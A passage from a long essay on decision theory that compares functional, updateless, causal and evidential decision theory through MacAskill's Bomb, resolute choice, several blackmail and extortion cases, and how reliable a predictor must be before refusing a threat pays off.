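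A commenter on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* thinks the two sides are interpreting the problem differently. Most readers assume that the situation in a thought experiment is really happening. In discussions of UDT, it may exist only in the predictor's calculations, and the agent's choice helps determine whether it ever becomes real. Another commenter found this incoherent, since whatever is happening to someone is real by definition. The first replied that an algorithm has a well-defined response to seeing a bomb even if nobody ever shows it one, so seeing a bomb doesn't prove that there is one. This explains why supporters of Left are so calm about choosing it, but it is less helpful to an agent who has been told, as part of the problem, that the bomb is real.

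### Optimal strategies in a one-player game

Demski also connects Bomb to game theory. We can draw the problem as a game with a single player and some moves by chance:

1. The simulated agent sees a bomb and takes a box.
2. Chance decides whether the predictor makes a mistake, with probability 1/10²⁴, and this settles whether the real Left box contains a bomb.
3. The real agent looks into the box and takes Left or Right. If she sees a bomb, she can't distinguish this move from the first one, so her strategy has to prescribe the same act for both.

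The best strategy for the whole game is to take Left whenever she sees a bomb. But if the game reaches the third step with a bomb in the box, Left is her worst option from there on. Demski describes UDT as requiring only the best overall strategy. CDT also requires the strategy to be best at every later point, which is the one-player counterpart of subgame perfection.

In the small threat game, the reason for that requirement was that the victim's plan to refuse wasn't credible. In Bomb, the predictor doesn't have to guess whether the agent would want to carry out her plan, because it has already watched a simulation of her do it. A critic of Left therefore can't appeal to credibility and has to claim directly that a rational agent does what is best from the present moment on, which restates Guaranteed Payoffs.

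### Judging acts and judging agents

MacAskill thinks that much of the disagreement comes from confusing a criterion of rightness, which is a standard for judging which acts are right, with a decision procedure, which is the method someone should use when choosing. In chess, the standard of success is checkmate, but a player will do better by following rules such as not bringing the queen out too early than by thinking only about checkmate. Similarly, a utilitarian may do more good by following rules like "almost never lie" than by calculating the effects of every act.

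CDT and EDT are criteria for whether an act is right. MacAskill reads Yudkowsky and Soares as mostly asking which decision procedure would bring an agent the most utility over her life, and then calling an act right if it conforms to that procedure. He compares this to rule-consequentialism, which judges rules by their results and acts by whether they follow the best rules. On such a view, an act can be right even if another would have had better results. In his view, FDT isn't really a rival to CDT, because it answers a different question. He also thinks the best procedure depends on the world the agent lives in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would want his child to follow something else.

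MacAskill's own proposal is a global version of CDT, on which the right act, disposition, character or rule is the one that maximises expected utility. These can conflict, so the right kind of person may cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas (games in which each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect), even though defecting is the right act. This extends the compromise that some causal decision theorists accept in Newcomb's problem. MacAskill doesn't call it "rational irrationality", since no single thing is both rational and irrational.

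Bentham's Bulldog takes the same position on Parfit's hitchhiker. In this case, a driver finds someone dying in the desert and will rescue her only if he predicts that she will pay him after they reach the city. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be irrational for her to pay once she is there, though beforehand she should want to bind herself to pay. When a commenter asked whether he would pay if he were standing at the cash machine, he said he wasn't sure and that it would depend on his psychology.

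This separation of acts from agents has an awkward consequence, which another commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's essay raised about Newcomb's problem. If a rational agent follows the verdict that two-boxing is rational, the predictor foresees it and she loses the million. If she doesn't follow it, she must somehow ignore what she believes to be rational. A defender of two-boxing accepted the second possibility: "The ideal agent one-boxes; the ideal act is two-boxing." This position is consistent, but it implies that an ideal agent doesn't perform the ideal act.

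Demski objects that MacAskill's levels can't be kept separate. If we can evaluate anything, we can evaluate an algorithm's output on a given input. Under global CDT, the best output in Bomb is Left, so long as intervening on the algorithm also changes what the predictor's copy does. He thinks the best procedure should follow the best policy, and the best policy should take the best action. He also notes that CDT and EDT would often recommend adopting FDT for future problems, whereas FDT would recommend keeping FDT.

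*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) shows that a decision theory isn't always at fault when it fails to recommend itself. Suppose someone knows that a coin landed heads, but also knows that she will forget this before she can bet on it. She would rather follow the rule "always bet on heads" than her own decision theory, but only because she will have worse information when she chooses. An agent in Bomb can't give this excuse, because she has more information once she sees the bomb, and yet her earlier self would still have wanted to restrict her choice.

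### Resolute choice and cohesive decision theory

MacAskill distinguishes the best disposition from the rational act. Some philosophers have tried to connect the two by arguing that carrying out a good plan is itself rational.

Edward McClennen calls his version resolute choice and defends it in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (1993), he argues that people gain from treating certain rules as real constraints on what they may choose. Under the standard theory of rational choice, they can treat a rule only as a "maxim", which leaves them with a second-best outcome.

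But why should a later self obey an earlier one if it now prefers something else? The philosopher Adrian Piper discusses McClennen's answer in the chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice* of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*. The earlier self has some control over the later one, and the later self has its own incentive to comply where resolute choice gives the best outcome. Piper explains that the agent must be able to defend the plan both when she makes it and when she carries it out, on the grounds that coordinating her choices over time saves resources that both selves value.

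Resolute choice therefore gives only doubtful support to Left. Nothing in Bomb implies that the agent made a plan. Even if she did, her later self gains nothing from burning and will have no further choices to coordinate. The hitchhiker fits McClennen's theory more easily, because she is alive when she has to pay and can see how the plan has benefited her.

Meacham's cohesive decision theory requires less of the agent. It grew out of a dispute about agents who can't bind themselves, which he illustrates with a case called Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to Eve, and offers them to her one at a time within two minutes. If she accepts infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. A single piece never makes the difference between accepting finitely many and infinitely many, so she does better to accept each one. She accepts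 them all and ends with 1 − 10 = −9, but she would have had 0 if she had refused every piece.

The philosophers Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who published the case in 2004, blame Eve's inability to bind herself rather than her decision theory. Meacham generalises their defence into the Binding Principle, on which a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. A follower of EDT could use this principle to excuse paying $100 nearly every time in Bomb, since she would have bound herself to Left beforehand if she could.

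Meacham rejects the principle. A problem in which the agent can bind herself is a different problem, he argues, and how well a theory handles it is irrelevant to how well it handles the original one. The excuse might work if every theory led unbound agents into the same trouble, but some theories don't. His example is a theory that tells the agent to do whatever she would have bound herself to do if she had been able to. It ranks strategies by

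CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w if CS) × iu(w),

where CS is a comprehensive strategy, which assigns an act to every decision problem she might face, w runs over possible worlds, and ic and iu are her initial probabilities and utilities. She then performs the act that the best strategy assigns to her present situation. She needs no willpower and no earlier plan, which Meacham gives as the difference from McClennen's theory.

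This theory is very close to UDT, but its recommendation in Bomb depends on how we read "w if CS". On an evidential reading, a strategy of taking Left is strong evidence that there will be no bomb, so the theory recommends Left. On a causal reading, the recommendation depends on when the predictor made the forecast. If the predictor made it before the agent was born, her strategy has no effect on whether there is a bomb, and the best strategy is to take Right if she sees one.

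Meacham considers the natural objection that an agent should do what seems reasonable by her current probabilities, not her initial ones. He thinks this begs the question, because if "reasonable" means "maximises expected utility by current probabilities", the objection assumes the standard theory. He says his own theory would be justified by giving the intuitively correct answers. Bomb, which MacAskill published nine years later, is a hard case for the evidential version of Meacham's theory by that test, since many people find the theory's answer absurd.

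### The great commitment

Bomb* comes from a July 2026 proposal to end the argument by giving up the claim that Left is rational. The proposal starts from the premise that everyone accepts the value of committing oneself before meeting certain kinds of predictor. It then recommends committing now, once and for all, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. The proposal calls this the "great commitment", and the study of what it covers "commitment theory". Decision theory can remain the study of which choices are rational, while commitment theory deals with how we should make our future selves act irrationally.

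Someone who has made the great commitment acts like a follower of FDT. In the proposal's example, she faces Bomb*, terrified and fully aware that Right would save her, but takes Left because she can't bring herself to betray her past self. The author admits that whether a real person could do this is an empirical question, and offers the proposal mainly to make FDT's recommendations less strange to people who find them absurd. The author personally thinks that FDT's supporters are closer to the truth.

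Unlike global CDT, the great commitment covers situations the agent never anticipated. When one comes up, she works out what she would have committed to and does that.

According to the proposal, making this commitment is tautologically good, but that depends on when the agent makes it. If she commits before Omega examines her, she can influence the forecast. If she commits afterwards, the bomb is already there or it isn't, and a follower of CDT has no reason to include Omega's boxes in the commitment. The proposal's answer is that, for practical purposes, nobody has been predicting us closely enough for our earlier selves to matter. That may well be true of ordinary life, but in Bomb* Omega has predicted the agent that closely, so her reason for burning depends on whether she committed before the forecast.

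The four views compare as follows.

| View | What must the agent have done beforehand? | Is it rational to take Left on seeing the bomb? |
|---|---|---|
| Global CDT | Nothing | No, though the disposition may have been worth having |
| Great commitment | Committed to whatever it would have been good to commit to | No, but she takes it |
| Resolute choice | Made a plan that she can defend both then and now | Doubtful, since she gains nothing from it now |
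| Cohesive decision theory (evidential) | Nothing | Yes |

### An agent who cares only about herself

So far the argument has taken the agent's values for granted. Wei Dai thinks one version of the Bomb argument succeeds, at least against applying UDT to humans. In that version, a selfish agent cares nothing for her copies and so takes Right. He said he didn't know how to answer her unless someone could show that such values are mistaken.

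A commenter suggested that she could still follow UDT from the moment she sees the bomb if she redefined her utility function to count only copies who had failed to commit and then seen a bomb. UDT would then recommend Right. Wei Dai agreed that this would work, but said she would no longer be selfish in the original sense and would have different, perhaps alien, values that she might reasonably hesitate to adopt. He also doubted that a human could make such a change binding.

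Bentham's Bulldog makes the same appeal to self-interest in response to the suggestion that the agent might be the simulation. He argues that if she were, she would care about her simulated self and not about the person outside. He adds that she can know she isn't the simulation, because we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious. A reader replied that an imagined Bentham's Bulldog would make the same argument and be wrong. The reader agreed with him about pure self-interest, but said that a simulated agent who is about to vanish has nothing to lose by helping the real one, so a little goodwill would change her choice.

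How much goodwill she needs depends on what she already expects to do. Suppose she values a dollar to the real agent as much as g dollars to herself. If she is the simulation, taking Left saves the real agent $100, which is worth 100g to her. If she is real, taking Left costs her about $10 million. If an agent disposed to take Left sees a bomb, the chance that she is real is only about 1/10²⁴. Left is then better for her if g is above 10⁻¹⁹, so almost any goodwill is enough to keep her on Left. An agent disposed to take Right has about an even chance of being real, so Left is better for her only if g is above roughly 100,000, which is more than any normal amount of goodwill.

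### Committing before the forecast

The parties agree that, before the predictor examines her, an agent should want to be disposed to take Left. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that this disposition makes her better off in expectation, but still thinks acting on it is irrational. Wei Dai's selfish agent would like to have committed to Left before she opened her eyes. Global CDT also favours the disposition if she can acquire it in time to influence the forecast.

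Suppose someone offers a follower of CDT a device that will force her hand to the Left box. Before the forecast, if she knows that she would otherwise take Right, she expects to lose about $100 without the device and 10⁻¹⁷ dollars with it, so she should be willing to pay almost $100 for it. A follower of UDT wouldn't need it, because she would take Left anyway. But if the CDT follower is wearing the device when she sees a bomb, she should be willing to pay up to $9,999,900 to get it off.

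## Should a victim of blackmail pay?

A blackmailer wants the victim's money and would rather leave someone alone than threaten a person who will refuse. Blackmail therefore gives the predictor a motive to respond to the agent's policy. The predictor in Bomb has no such motive, because nobody there wants the agent's $100.

### Mechanical Blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case they call Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and the agent, and its publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. She has written a computer program that, once started, sends the agent a letter and then publishes the information unless the agent pays $1,000 within 24 hours. Even the blackmailer can't stop the program after starting it. She predicts the agent perfectly, and she starts the program if and only if she predicts that the agent would pay on receiving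 the letter. The agent receives the letter. Should the agent pay?

This is a threat of mutual destruction, and the program is the blackmailer's commitment device. It makes a wrong forecast very expensive for her. If q is the probability that the agent refuses, starting the program is worth

(1 − q) × 1,000 − q × 1,000,000 = 1,000 − 1,001,000q

dollars to the blackmailer. This is above zero only if q is below about 0.1%, so she needs to be at least 99.9% sure that the agent will pay.

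Under CDT, the agent takes as given that the program is running, since nothing she does now can change that. Paying stops the program and costs $1,000, while refusing lets it finish and costs $1,000,000, so CDT recommends paying.

EDT gives the same answer. The agent conditions on the letter, which tells her that the program is running, and compares the same two losses. (If the predictor were literally perfect, "I have the letter and I refuse" would have probability zero, and EDT could not evaluate refusing at all. Any small chance of error removes this difficulty.)

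An agent who follows FDT doesn't hold the letter fixed. She compares what would happen under each output that her decision procedure could give on seeing a letter:

- If the output is "pay", the blackmailer foresees this and starts the program, and the agent loses $1,000.
- If the output is "refuse", the blackmailer foresees this and leaves her alone, and the agent loses nothing.

FDT therefore recommends refusing. The blackmailer can work this out too, so she never sends the letter to an agent who follows FDT.

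Yudkowsky and Soares then let the blackmailer make mistakes. Suppose that she wrongly expects payment from a refuser with probability 0.0009. The policy of refusing costs 0.0009 × 1,000,000 = $900 on average, compared with $1,000 for the policy of paying. FDT still recommends refusing, even though an agent with the letter in her hand now knows that she is one of the mistakes. If the error rate is above 0.1%, FDT recommends paying. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as an example of a rate at which she pays, but refusing would then cost only $110 on average, so they presumably meant 0.11%.)

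Soares and Fallenstein published an earlier version, Counterfactual Blackmail, in which the victim is an AI system that trades on the stock market. A researcher who has its source code can release a virus that would crash the market and cost the researcher and the AI system at least $150 million each. Only a payment of $100 million will deactivate the virus. An agent that follows CDT pays, and Soares and Fallenstein count this against CDT because the researcher would never have released the virus against an agent that refuses.

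As in Bomb, an agent can want to bind herself in advance to a choice she would otherwise reject. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that CDT and EDT agents would both pay to bind themselves to refuse the blackmailer.

### One dollar to avoid ruin

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines that you have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it became public, and that you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. He thinks that of course you should pay, and that FDT's advice to refuse is insane.

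He stipulates that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so even someone who follows FDT could receive the demand. He also stipulates that you are certain you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing sends no useful signal to later blackmailers. The only reason left for refusing is that people who refuse rarely receive such demands. Schwarz replies, "You are being blackmailed. Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

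FDT recommends refusing only if the blackmailer is reliable enough. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and people who would pay always receive the demand, refusing is the better policy only if fewer than one in a million people who would refuse receive it by mistake. If the blackmailer makes mistakes more often, FDT also recommends paying the dollar. A victim whom FDT tells to accept ruin is therefore extremely unlucky, like the agent who takes Left and burns.

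Stuart Armstrong complains about examples like this one, in which one loss is much larger than the other. He thinks such extreme stakes tempt people to take the safe option out of fear or convenience, which distorts the intuition the example is supposed to isolate. The tiny price does make refusal look worse. But Schwarz's argument would be the same if the blackmailer wanted $500,000 to prevent a loss of $1,000,000, since the victim still could not avoid being blackmailed.

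A defender of FDT replied to Schwarz that someone who refuses to pay is probably only a hypothetical victim whom the blackmailer is imagining. This is a version of the argument that the agent in Bomb might be the simulation. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is the real version of himself and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. He saw roughly what the defender meant, but found no argument that it mattered to rational choice.

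Schwarz admits that his own verdict isn't much of an argument either, because neither side can prove its view from neutral premises. He then turns to the claim that followers of FDT do better. Among people who have received the demand, those who pay lose a dollar and those who refuse are ruined. But refusers can come out ahead if we also count how often people receive demands. Schwarz grants that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on average across a population. He prefers to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent got into them, though he says he can't prove that this is the better test.

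Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem. This excludes problems where a predictor punishes people simply for following FDT, but not problems where the predictor responds to what they would do. Schwarz doubts that this standard is neutral. A causal decision theorist will say that the outcome of Newcomb's problem also depends on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. On that reading the problem isn't fair, so FDT's success in it doesn't support Yudkowsky and Soares's claim.

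Schwarz also points out that an agent can deter blackmail without following FDT. In his example, Stormy knows of an indiscretion by Donald and considers demanding hush money. If he refuses and exposes the blackmail, both suffer. But if Donald is so proud that he would rather take Stormy down with him than submit, CDT recommends refusing. Stormy can foresee this as easily as a refusal based on FDT, so she leaves him alone.

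In Mechanical Blackmail, refusing is better for the agent only if she values the blackmailer's downfall at more than $999,000, the extra amount she loses by refusing. An agent that spiteful prefers the outcome of refusing even when the blackmailer has made a mistake, so refusing doesn't violate Guaranteed Payoffs. Spite is therefore a good answer to anyone who thinks that only FDT can protect people from blackmail. It doesn't help a victim who has received the letter and cares only about the money, because refusing still leaves her $999,000 worse off than paying.

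### Ransomware

Armstrong argues that refusing looks less strange if we think of Bomb as a game between a criminal and a victim. In his version, the predictor is an extortionist who uses ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's data until the victim pays, and the agent is a company. Putting a bomb in Left corresponds to encrypting the company's data, taking Right to paying $100 to get the data back, and taking Left despite the bomb to refusing and accepting a large loss. The extortionist forecasts the company's response before attacking, and encrypts the data and leaves a note only if he expects payment.

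Unlike Bomb, Armstrong's version assumes that the extortionist also loses if the company refuses, because he has wasted a hack and may face the police and bad publicity. This explains why the extortionist leaves refusers alone, whereas the predictor in Bomb does so only because MacAskill stipulates it. In the ransomware version, the company also pays the $100 to the extortionist, while nobody in Bomb gains from the agent's payment.

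The predictor in Bomb has nothing to lose, so the problem doesn't involve mutual destruction. Even the ransomware case would involve it only if the victim's refusal to pay ruined the extortionist, and a hack that earned nothing probably wouldn't do that.

The more a threatener would lose by carrying out a threat, the more easily a victim can deter it. Suppose a threatener gains g if the victim pays and loses l if the victim refuses. The threat is then worthwhile only if the probability of refusal is below g/(g + l). *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example where the threatener loses relatively little. Alice and Bob each have $10,000, and Alice can press a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500. She threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. The table compares her position with those of other threateners, assuming that each carries out the threat if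 the victim refuses.

| Case | Gain if the victim pays | Loss if the victim refuses | Chance of refusal that deters the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | About 0.1% |
| The small threat game | 10 | 100 | About 9% |
| Counterfactual Blackmail | $100 million | $150 million | 40% |
| Alice and Bob | $1,000 | $500 | About 67% |
| Ransomware, if refusal cost the extortionist nothing | $100 | $0 | Only certain refusal |

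A threat of mutual destruction is easy to deter because even a slight chance of refusal makes it not worth making. But an extortionist who loses nothing from a refusal will target anyone who might pay, which is why Armstrong's added assumption matters in practice. A policy of refusing also won't deter someone who has already committed to making the threat, whether or not they predict the victim will pay.

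Armstrong describes the rare company that refuses and loses its data as suffering a loss that comes with a good policy. Games often require players to accept a loss in one branch to gain in others. He says that critics judge the branch while defenders judge the policy, and he doesn't think the word "rational" settles who is correct. The comparison makes Left seem more familiar. But if the company's data is already encrypted and it will never face another extortionist, Schwarz can raise the same objection to its refusal.

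### XOR Blackmail

Sometimes a demand for money arrives with bad news that the sender has no power over. *Cheating Death in Damascus* presents such a case under the name XOR Blackmail, after the logician's term for "exactly one of the two". An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true. The predictor then sends her a letter if and only if exactly one of these statements is true:

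- The rumour is false, and she will pay the predictor $1,000 on receiving the letter.
- The rumour is true, and she will not pay on receiving the letter.

The letter explains all this, and the agent receives it.

The letter only provides evidence and, despite the name, isn't a threat. The predictor can't give her termites or take them away, and will do nothing to her if she refuses.

EDT nevertheless recommends paying. Given that she has the letter, paying means the house is clean and she loses only $1,000, while refusing means there are termites and she loses $1,000,000. CDT recommends refusing, because paying has no effect on whether there are termites and costs her an extra $1,000. FDT also recommends refusing, because her decision procedure affects when she receives the letter but not whether there are termites.

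The table shows what each policy leads to if the predictor makes no mistakes.

| Policy | The house has termites | The house is clean |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on receiving the letter | No letter; she loses $1,000,000 | Letter; she loses $1,000 |
| Refuse on receiving the letter | Letter; she loses $1,000,000 | No letter; she loses nothing |

If the probability of termites is p, a policy of paying costs an average of 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p) dollars, and a policy of refusing costs 1,000,000p. Refusing therefore saves $1,000 × (1 − p) on average. *Cheating Death in Damascus* also concludes that refusing is better, but it gives the saving as $1,000 because its formula includes the $1,000 payment even when the payer has termites, in which case she gets no letter and doesn't pay.

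The waste is easier to see in Evidential Blackmail, an earlier version by Soares and Fallenstein. A trading agent faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a researcher sends a similar message asking for $100 million. An agent that refuses loses an average of 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million. An agent that follows EDT pays whenever there is no scandal, so it loses an average of 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million.

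When an act is merely a symptom of something bad, defenders of EDT usually reply that an agent who knows her own motives has already learned whatever the act would reveal. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this reply doesn't help with XOR Blackmail. Even an EDT agent with perfect self-knowledge pays, because the letter itself links refusing with termites.

XOR Blackmail is thus a test of EDT, and it doesn't support refusing to pay in Mechanical Blackmail. A victim who refuses in XOR Blackmail loses nothing by it, because paying wouldn't remove the termites, whereas one who refuses in Mechanical Blackmail loses $999,000 that she could have saved. Under CDT, the victim pays only when paying prevents harm, so she pays in Mechanical Blackmail and refuses in XOR Blackmail.

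### Threats, offers and bargains

An agent who adopts a rule of refusing threats has to be able to recognise them. If she refused to pay whenever someone would respond to nonpayment in a way she disliked, she couldn't buy groceries, because a shop withholds them from people who don't pay.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion explains that threats and offers have the same logical form: P will bring about some consequence if and only if Q does a certain thing. To tell them apart, we compare the outcome Q likes less with a baseline, which is how things would normally have gone for Q. A robber who will harm a passer-by if she keeps her valuables is making a threat, because being harmed is worse than her baseline. A salesman who will withhold a holiday unless the customer pays for it is making an offer, because going without a free holiday is normal.

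The main difficulty is choosing the baseline. Kiener's *Coercion* describes Robert Nozick's distinction between a statistical baseline, which is what normally happens, and a moral baseline, which is what ought to happen. Suppose your neighbour plays loud music every night and says he will turn it down for $10 a night. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat if he owes you a quiet night. When the two baselines conflict, Nozick would use the one the recipient prefers, which here is the quiet night, so the neighbour is threatening you. Michael Gorr takes a similar view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*. If Jones strongly disapproves of Smith's television watching and Smith offers to change it for a fee, Gorr counts this as coercion.

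These baselines help philosophers decide whether someone's consent is valid or whether she is to blame for what she did under pressure. A policy of refusing needs a different test, and one participant in an online discussion of extortion suggested asking what reputation you would like to have. You benefit if extortionists expect you to refuse and trading partners expect you to accept.

By this test, the neighbour's motive matters. Suppose that a quiet night is worth $30 to you and he charges $10 for one. If he loves loud music, he will play it whether or not he expects money, so a reputation for refusing leaves you with the noise, and paying would make you $20 better off. But if he plays music only to make people pay him to stop, a reputation for refusing gets you quiet nights for free, and a reputation for paying costs you $10 a night. Your options tonight are the same in both cases, so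 you can classify his proposal only by working out what he would do if he expected no money. But a neighbour who is extorting you has good reason to claim that he loves music.

Kiener notes that a blackmailer may threaten to do something legitimate in itself, such as reporting a crime to the police. Some theorists who define coercion by its wrongness therefore add that attaching such an act to a demand can be wrong. An agent deciding whether to adopt a policy of refusing can use the reputation test here too, without settling whether the threat is wrong. She needs to know whether the blackmailer would have left her alone if he had expected a refusal.

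Bargaining is harder to separate from extortion. *Coercion (2026)*, a university handout on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, gives the example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he is only making them a poorer offer. Suppose an item costs him $40 and is worth $100 to a buyer, and he asks for $90. If he knew that she never paid more than $60, he would sell it to her for $60. She would be better off with a reputation for refusing to pay $90, so the reputation test wrongly classifies his price as a threat. If she refused because of this test, the merchant could equally refuse to sell for less than $80. They would make no deal, although any price between $40 and $100 would benefit both.

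The rule therefore needs a second condition, which is that refusing must leave the agent worse off than if the other person had never considered making a demand. The buyer who walks away is no worse off than if the merchant had ignored her, but the victim of Mechanical Blackmail who refuses is $1,000,000 worse off than if the blackmailer had ignored her. The condition also gives the right answer about both neighbours, because the music lover would have made the noise anyway and the extortionist wouldn't have.

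You may still be unsure whether your neighbour is a music lover or an extortionist. Refusing to pay a music lover costs you the $20 a night you would have gained by paying him, while paying an extortionist costs you $10 a night. If he knows your policy before he chooses whether to play, refusing is the better policy only if you think he is more than two-thirds likely to be an extortionist.

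## How reliable must the prediction be?

The decision about the noisy neighbour is one instance of a general condition for refusing. Suppose that people with a policy of refusing receive a demand with probability r, and people with a policy of paying receive it with probability s. Let H be the harm that follows a refusal and P the price of avoiding it. If the threatener carries out every refused threat and leaves everyone who pays alone, a policy of refusing costs rH on average and a policy of paying costs sP. Refusing is therefore the better policy when

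rH < sP, or equivalently r/s < P/H.

For the neighbour, H is $30, P is $10 and s is 1, so r, the probability that he is a music lover, must be below one third. The probability that he is not must therefore be above two thirds, which is the same threshold as before.

Because the condition depends on the ratio of r to s, it isn't enough that refusers rarely receive demands. If a blackmailer threatens one in a million refusers and one in a million payers, refusing gains nothing.

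### From a $1 price to a price near the harm

In Schwarz's example, with a $1 demand and a ruin as bad as losing $1,000,000, refusing is the better policy only if r/s is below one in a million. Even if a blackmailer wrongly threatens only one refuser in 10,000, a policy of refusing him costs $100 on average and a policy of paying him costs at most $1, so FDT would recommend paying. The victim would also struggle to confirm that a blackmailer was reliable enough for her to refuse. To be 95% confident from his record alone that he threatens fewer than one refuser in a million, she would need to know of about three million refusers, none of whom he had threatened.

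If the price rises to $900,000, refusing is the better policy as long as r/s is below 0.9. A blackmailer who threatens 50% of payers and 40% of refusers is hardly better at picking victims than one who chooses at random, but refusing still costs less on average ($400,000, compared with $450,000 for paying).

If a predictor is right with probability a about both people who would pay and people who would refuse, and threatens exactly those he expects to pay, then s = a and r = 1 − a, so refusing is better when a is above H/(H + P).

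| Price | Harm | r/s must be below | Accuracy must be above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 99.9999% |
| $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| $100,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.1 | 90.9% |
| $900,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.9 | 52.6% |

FDT's recommendation to refuse looks worst when the demand is $1, but FDT would recommend refusing that demand less often than any other.

Some threateners don't try to predict how their targets will respond. Suppose 1% of blackmailers send their demand to everybody and the rest predict perfectly. Then r is 0.01 and s is 1. Someone facing a harm of $1,000,000 should therefore pay any demand below $10,000 and refuse any above it, so a blackmailer who knows this will ask for $9,999.

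### Doubts about the set-up of Bomb

Blackmailers who threaten everybody have a counterpart in Bomb. The earlier calculation trusted the predictor, whose only failures were rare mistakes. Let d instead be the agent's prior probability that the bomb is there whatever she would choose, perhaps because the predictor is a fraud. With D as the cost of burning to death, the policy of taking Left costs

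dD + (1 − d) × D/10²⁴,

which is about dD unless d is minute. The policy of taking Right costs $100. With D = $10 million, Left is the better policy only if d is below 100/10,000,000, or 1 in 100,000. If her doubt is any larger than that, UDT recommends Right, as does FDT.

The same figure appeared in the discussion of Guaranteed Payoffs, where it applied to the agent's probability, after looking into the box, that the bomb was real. Here it applies to her probability, before looking, that a bomb would be there regardless of her policy.

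Some doubts favour Left. If the agent suspects that the bomb is a dud, or that she is hallucinating it, taking Left carries less expected harm. Only the suspicion that a real bomb would be there anyway counts towards d.

Nobody could establish a failure rate of 1 in 10²⁴ by checking a predictor's record. Even a perfect record with all of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived would support only a claim of about one error in 30 billion. The agent would have to rely on what somebody told her about the predictor, and such reports are surely wrong more often than once in 100,000 times, so a real person's d should be higher than that. In practice, then, followers of all four theories should take Right. When a mistaken refusal would be catastrophic, as with a false alarm in a nuclear warning system, even a slight doubt can outweigh the entire benefit of a policy of refusing.

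This doesn't answer MacAskill's objection, though. He can stipulate that d is zero, or one in a billion, and ask what a rational agent would do then. UDT and FDT recommend Left, and if that is the wrong answer, it doesn't help that nobody will ever get to act on it.

A critic can also lower the stakes so that the theories disagree even when the agent has an ordinary amount of doubt. Replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine raises the threshold for d from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, so the theories still disagree about what an agent with a 2% doubt should do.

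### Can the agent change her own chance of a threat?

So far r and s have been the rates at which refusers and payers receive threats. But one group may receive fewer threats for a reason other than its policy, so adopting that policy would not reduce the threats an individual receives.

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* imagines a predictor in Newcomb's problem who knows only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. A blackmailer could also rely on nationality. Suppose half his potential victims are Scottish and half are English, 90% of the Scots would refuse, and 90% of the English would pay. He threatens all the English and none of the Scots, demanding $500 to prevent a loss of $1,000. He then threatens 10% of refusers and 90% of payers, so refusers lose $100 on average and payers lose $450.

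Nobody would gain by becoming a refuser, even though refusers do better on average. An English victim receives the demand whatever her policy is, so she loses $1,000 by refusing and $500 by paying. A Scot never receives the demand, so changing policy would make no difference.

An agent who follows FDT therefore wants to know how likely the threat would be given each possible output of her decision procedure. This depends on what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence, which holds when two physical systems compute the same function. They compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two working calculators far apart. Neither affects the other, but both will show 7336 if someone enters 6288 + 1048 on each. If both calculators are pink, that is a coincidence, and choosing a green one instead wouldn't change the colour of the other. An imperfect model of the agent weakens the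 dependence without removing it.

The method of prediction therefore matters to FDT as well as its accuracy. In Newcomb's problem, it makes the following difference:

- **Simulation.** The predictor runs the agent's procedure, so the forecast changes with its output. FDT recommends one-boxing.
- **A shrewd guess.** Someone who knows the agent well may have a rough model of how she reasons. FDT recommends one-boxing if the guess follows her reasoning closely enough.
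- **A gene.** The predictor checks for a gene that makes people likely to two-box. The agent would have the same gene whatever her procedure's output, so FDT recommends two-boxing.
- **Nationality.** This can't change with her decision either, and FDT again recommends two-boxing.

An FDT agent has reason to one-box when the prediction comes from a simulation that is right only 60% of the time, but not when it comes from a gene test that is right 99.9% of the time.

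MacAskill objects that few ways of predicting people involve running their algorithm. A predictor might rely on the agent's past choices, or paint a box in her favourite colour. FDT would then recommend two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, although the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to be a main reason for adopting the theory. Abram Demski suggested that Yudkowsky and Soares could accept two-boxing in such cases. MacAskill answers that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. The blackmail example gives Demski some support, since it would be strange for an English victim to refuse just because refusers do well on average.

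Bentham's Bulldog makes the objection harder to accept by comparing a predictor who tests for a gene with one who runs a simulation. Each is right 99.9% of the time, and both are wrong about the same people. One box holds $1,000, and the other holds $3,000 if the predictor forecasts one-boxing and nothing otherwise. With the simulation, FDT values one-boxing at 0.999 × 3,000 = $2,997 and two-boxing at 0.001 × 4,000 + 0.999 × 1,000 = $1,003. With the gene test, FDT values two-boxing at $1,000 more than one-boxing, whatever the second box contains. He thinks it obvious that if two methods always give the same forecasts, it can't matter which one the predictor used.

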